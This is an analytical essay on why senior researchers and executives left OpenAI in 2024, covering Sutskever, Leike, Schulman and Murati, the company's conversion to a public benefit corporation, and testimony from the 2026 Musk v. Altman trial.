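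In late 2026 OpenAI no longer has a clear lead, but its models are still among the strongest available, alongside those of Anthropic and Google. The fact that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its haste doesn't show that haste caused OpenAI to lose its lead, because Anthropic sells to many of the same customers and also has strong reasons to hurry.

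## Why did senior people leave, and did the restructuring drive them out?

More than 20 researchers and executives left OpenAI in the first nine months of 2024. That was under 3% of the 770 people who worked there in November 2023, but the departures were news because the people leaving were senior. Kahn and colleagues wrote that by the end of September, only two of the 11 cofounders, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, still worked at the company full-time. But several of the others had gone years earlier, including Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018.

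The group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost far more than 3% of its members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. His count is rough, and he was a critic of the company who no longer worked there. But Goldman named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of the team researching how to control AI smarter than people. Kahn and colleagues later wrote that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned. If they took that figure from Kokotajlo, they applied it too broadly, because he did not count the people who work on the safety of current models.

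A group rarely loses nearly half its members in a few months through ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he said he could not speak for everyone who left. He complained that it had become harder to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. His own doubts began before the blip, but the removal of three safety-minded directors at the end of it "sealed the deal". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

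### Sutskever, Leike and Schulman

Sutskever apologized publicly for his part in firing Altman but never went back to work in the office, and he resigned in May 2024. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He did not explain the circumstances of his departure.

The known details of the attempt to bring Sutskever back come from other people. Seetharaman reports that Murati and Brockman told him the company was in disarray and might collapse without him. Altman also visited and expressed regret that others at OpenAI had not found a solution. The executives then could not agree on what Sutskever's role would be or how he would work with other researchers, including his successor as chief scientist, and OpenAI withdrew the offer.

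Sutskever's former colleagues believed he was seriously considering a return. If so, he had not given up on OpenAI over safety or anything else. The plan failed over who would do which job. Still, his next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion and promised to develop advanced AI without the distraction of releasing products, which suggests that OpenAI's commercial work had bothered him too.

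Leike resigned soon after Sutskever and was far more direct about his reasons. On 17 May, four days after the launch of GPT-4o, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and did not blame that launch. His statement is the best evidence for the safety explanation because he gave his own reason publicly when he left. He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved the team that he and Sutskever had led, which gave its remaining members a more ordinary reason to look for other work.

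John Schulman, another cofounder, left for Anthropic in August. He said publicly that he wanted to focus on safety research and hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. But Seetharaman reported that Schulman had told colleagues he was frustrated by the internal conflicts, disappointed that the company had failed to win back Sutskever, and worried that its original mission was losing importance.

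The private account of why Schulman left may well be closer to what he thought than the public one, since people who leave on good terms tend to be polite. But it is secondhand, and colleagues who shared his complaints may have remembered those parts best. Even if accurate, it mixes concern for the mission with weariness of the infighting. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

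### Murati, McGrew and Zoph

Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, the vice president who led post-training, all announced their departures on 25 September. Altman told staff that the three had decided "independently and amicably", and that OpenAI was announcing their departures together to allow a smooth handover. If so, the three resignations came out on the same day partly because of how the company scheduled its announcements.

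McGrew said he wanted a break and that releasing o1 was a good point to stop. Zoph called it a personal decision about the next stage of his career. Neither blamed the restructuring or the pace of launches. McGrew later advised Thinking Machines, which Zoph co-founded. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, after Thinking Machines parted ways with him.

The policy writer Dean Ball made the case for ordinary turnover that week in Hyperdimensional's *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition*. He wrote that senior executives leave technology companies all the time and that working at OpenAI is surely a grind. He also suggested, as one possibility among many, that OpenAI might now see AGI mainly as a matter of engineering, data centres and deals, which would call for different leaders. No public evidence clearly points to anything other than ordinary turnover for McGrew and Zoph. Ball was less sure about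 Murati, because Altman's note showed that she had told Altman she was leaving only hours before the staff heard.

Murati's reasons for leaving are the hardest to determine. Kahn and colleagues described her as caught between the researchers she managed and the commercial teams that wanted to ship their work, while also handling complaints about Brockman. Her spokesperson said that burnout and management struggles had nothing to do with her decision, that she was "coming off big wins" and felt it was the right time to go, and that dealing with staff conflicts was a normal part of a senior executive's job. A spokesperson for someone about to start a company has good reason to say this, but the reporters' view that the pressure took its toll was an inference.

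Altman's brief removal as CEO also left distrust. At a staff meeting on the day the board fired him, Murati said she had known 12 hours in advance, while the other executives said they had learned of it with everyone else. Some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him. According to Kahn and colleagues, staff speculated that Altman regarded her as disloyal and that investors disliked having a senior executive whose loyalty was in doubt.

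Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman shows that the suspicion had some basis. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Helen Toner, a director at the time of the ouster, testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. But Murati was the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Toner, who had wanted her to defend the firing, said she "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Murati had therefore disappointed both sides, and she worked under Altman for another ten months. These events probably had some effect on her decision to leave, but nobody has produced a statement from her or Altman saying so.

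### Brockman's leave

Brockman took a leave and returned in November 2024, so he does not belong among the departures. Reuters still described him as OpenAI's president when he testified in 2026 (Bensinger and Babu, 2026).

His leave matters more as evidence of infighting. He had no direct reports and joined whatever projects he liked, sometimes uninvited. Current and former employees told Seetharaman that he demanded last-minute changes to long-planned work, and Kahn and colleagues heard that he messaged staff at all hours. Employees had urged Altman for years to rein him in. These complaints are mostly about one man's habits, and some date from before ChatGPT made OpenAI a large business. The company's growth and fixed launch dates did not create those habits, though they may have made them harder to tolerate.

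### What Murati said under oath

Murati's recorded deposition, which the court played on 6 May 2026, is the fullest first-hand account of what she thought of Altman. Bensinger and Babu reported that she was worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to Harrison Dupré, she also answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had set other executives against one another.

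She said her problem with Altman was the chaos he created, not safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Field quotes her describing her concerns as "completely management related". (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk, which is probably a mistake, since Reuters and Business Insider both attribute it to Altman.) Her account counts against the simple explanation that she left because OpenAI had become reckless, although she also testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review.

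But management and commercial pressure are hard to separate in Murati's own complaints. Field describes a document she wrote for Altman in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, complaining of "constant panic", shifting priorities and doing everything fast. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that it didn't matter how they got there. If a manager keeps moving people between projects to reach a sales figure, the chaos has a commercial cause. The complaint also predates the restructuring plan by about two years.

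Murati's testimony is weaker evidence about why she resigned, because most of it concerns 2023 and earlier. At that time she wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. She also testified that Altman's habits made her job harder, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. If that was still true after he returned, his management may have contributed to her exit, but this is an inference.

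Altman took the stand on 12 May to rebut the testimony against his leadership, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Much of his defence was about Musk. He testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla and, according to Axios, wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) adds that Altman called Musk's exit in 2018 a boost to morale for employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. If true, this testimony damages Musk's claim to be guarding the original mission, but it does not answer what Murati said about Altman.

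Musk had a clear interest in the outcome because his company xAI competes with OpenAI. He sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, the reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Murati also runs a competitor, but her testimony was not tailored to Musk's case. She said her problem with Altman wasn't safety, which a witness trying to help Musk would probably not have said.

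Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle on appeal, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

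### The restructuring, from plan to result

Under the plan known to staff and investors in September 2024, OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would lose control of it, and investors' profits would no longer be capped. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from investors, who could take their money back if the company did not convert within two years. The round closed on 2 October at $6.6 billion and valued the company at $157 billion. From then on, the leadership had a very large financial reason to complete the conversion.

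News outlets also reported that Altman, who had never held equity in OpenAI, would receive some. He told staff there was no plan to give him a giant stake, and the final terms gave him none.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned in May, objected publicly on 29 September. She wrote that nonprofit control and the profit cap were part of why she had joined in 2019, and that removing them "feels like a step in the wrong direction". Ball had already replied to such critics that Anthropic and xAI had the same corporate form, and that nobody thought this made Anthropic careless about safety. He added that governance law is more developed for ordinary companies than for nonprofits.

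Ball is right that a company with this corporate form can take safety seriously. But Krueger objected to the loss of two specific safeguards, which OpenAI had used to attract people like her. Anthropic never promised those safeguards, so its corporate form has little bearing on whether OpenAI should keep its promises.

Altman argued that only a more conventional for-profit company could raise enough capital. OpenAI's lawyers similarly said at the trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The investors' two-year clause supports his argument, since it shows that they cared about the conversion. The result supports it only in part. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,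 received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint its board, while Microsoft received about 27%. The restructuring removed the profit cap, one of Krueger's two safeguards, but kept the other, nonprofit control, at least on paper. Investors evidently would accept a nonprofit in charge as long as their returns had no limit.

### Cause or coincidence?

The dates do not fit the idea that the restructuring plan drove people out. Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike and Krueger had all left before the plan was first publicly reported in June 2024. Insiders may have heard about it earlier, but none of the four cited it as a reason for leaving. Schulman left after those reports and did not mention the plan either. Only Murati, McGrew and Zoph left as the plan was becoming firm, and the evidence about them either suggests other reasons or does not show why they left.

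Where some of them went next also suggests that the restructuring didn't drive them out. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, which sells AI products and already had the corporate form that OpenAI was about to adopt. Zoph returned to OpenAI three months after it completed the conversion. He may have needed a job, but returning would be an odd choice for someone who had left over the company's structure.

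Altman was probably right when he denied in Turin that the departures were related to the restructuring, at least about the people whose reasons are known. But the article made a broader claim than the one he denied. OpenAI had been turning into a business since well before it planned to change its legal form. Leike openly blamed this commercial turn. Schulman did so in private, if his colleagues reported him accurately, and Kokotajlo believed that it had worn down many of the AGI safety staff. The commercial turn therefore contributed to these departures. For Murati it was at most one cause among several, and hard to separate from Altman's management and the aftermath of his brief removal in 2023.

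The conflict with safety staff has also continued after the restructuring. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust, an accusation they dispute. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three say their dismissals will make colleagues afraid to raise concerns.
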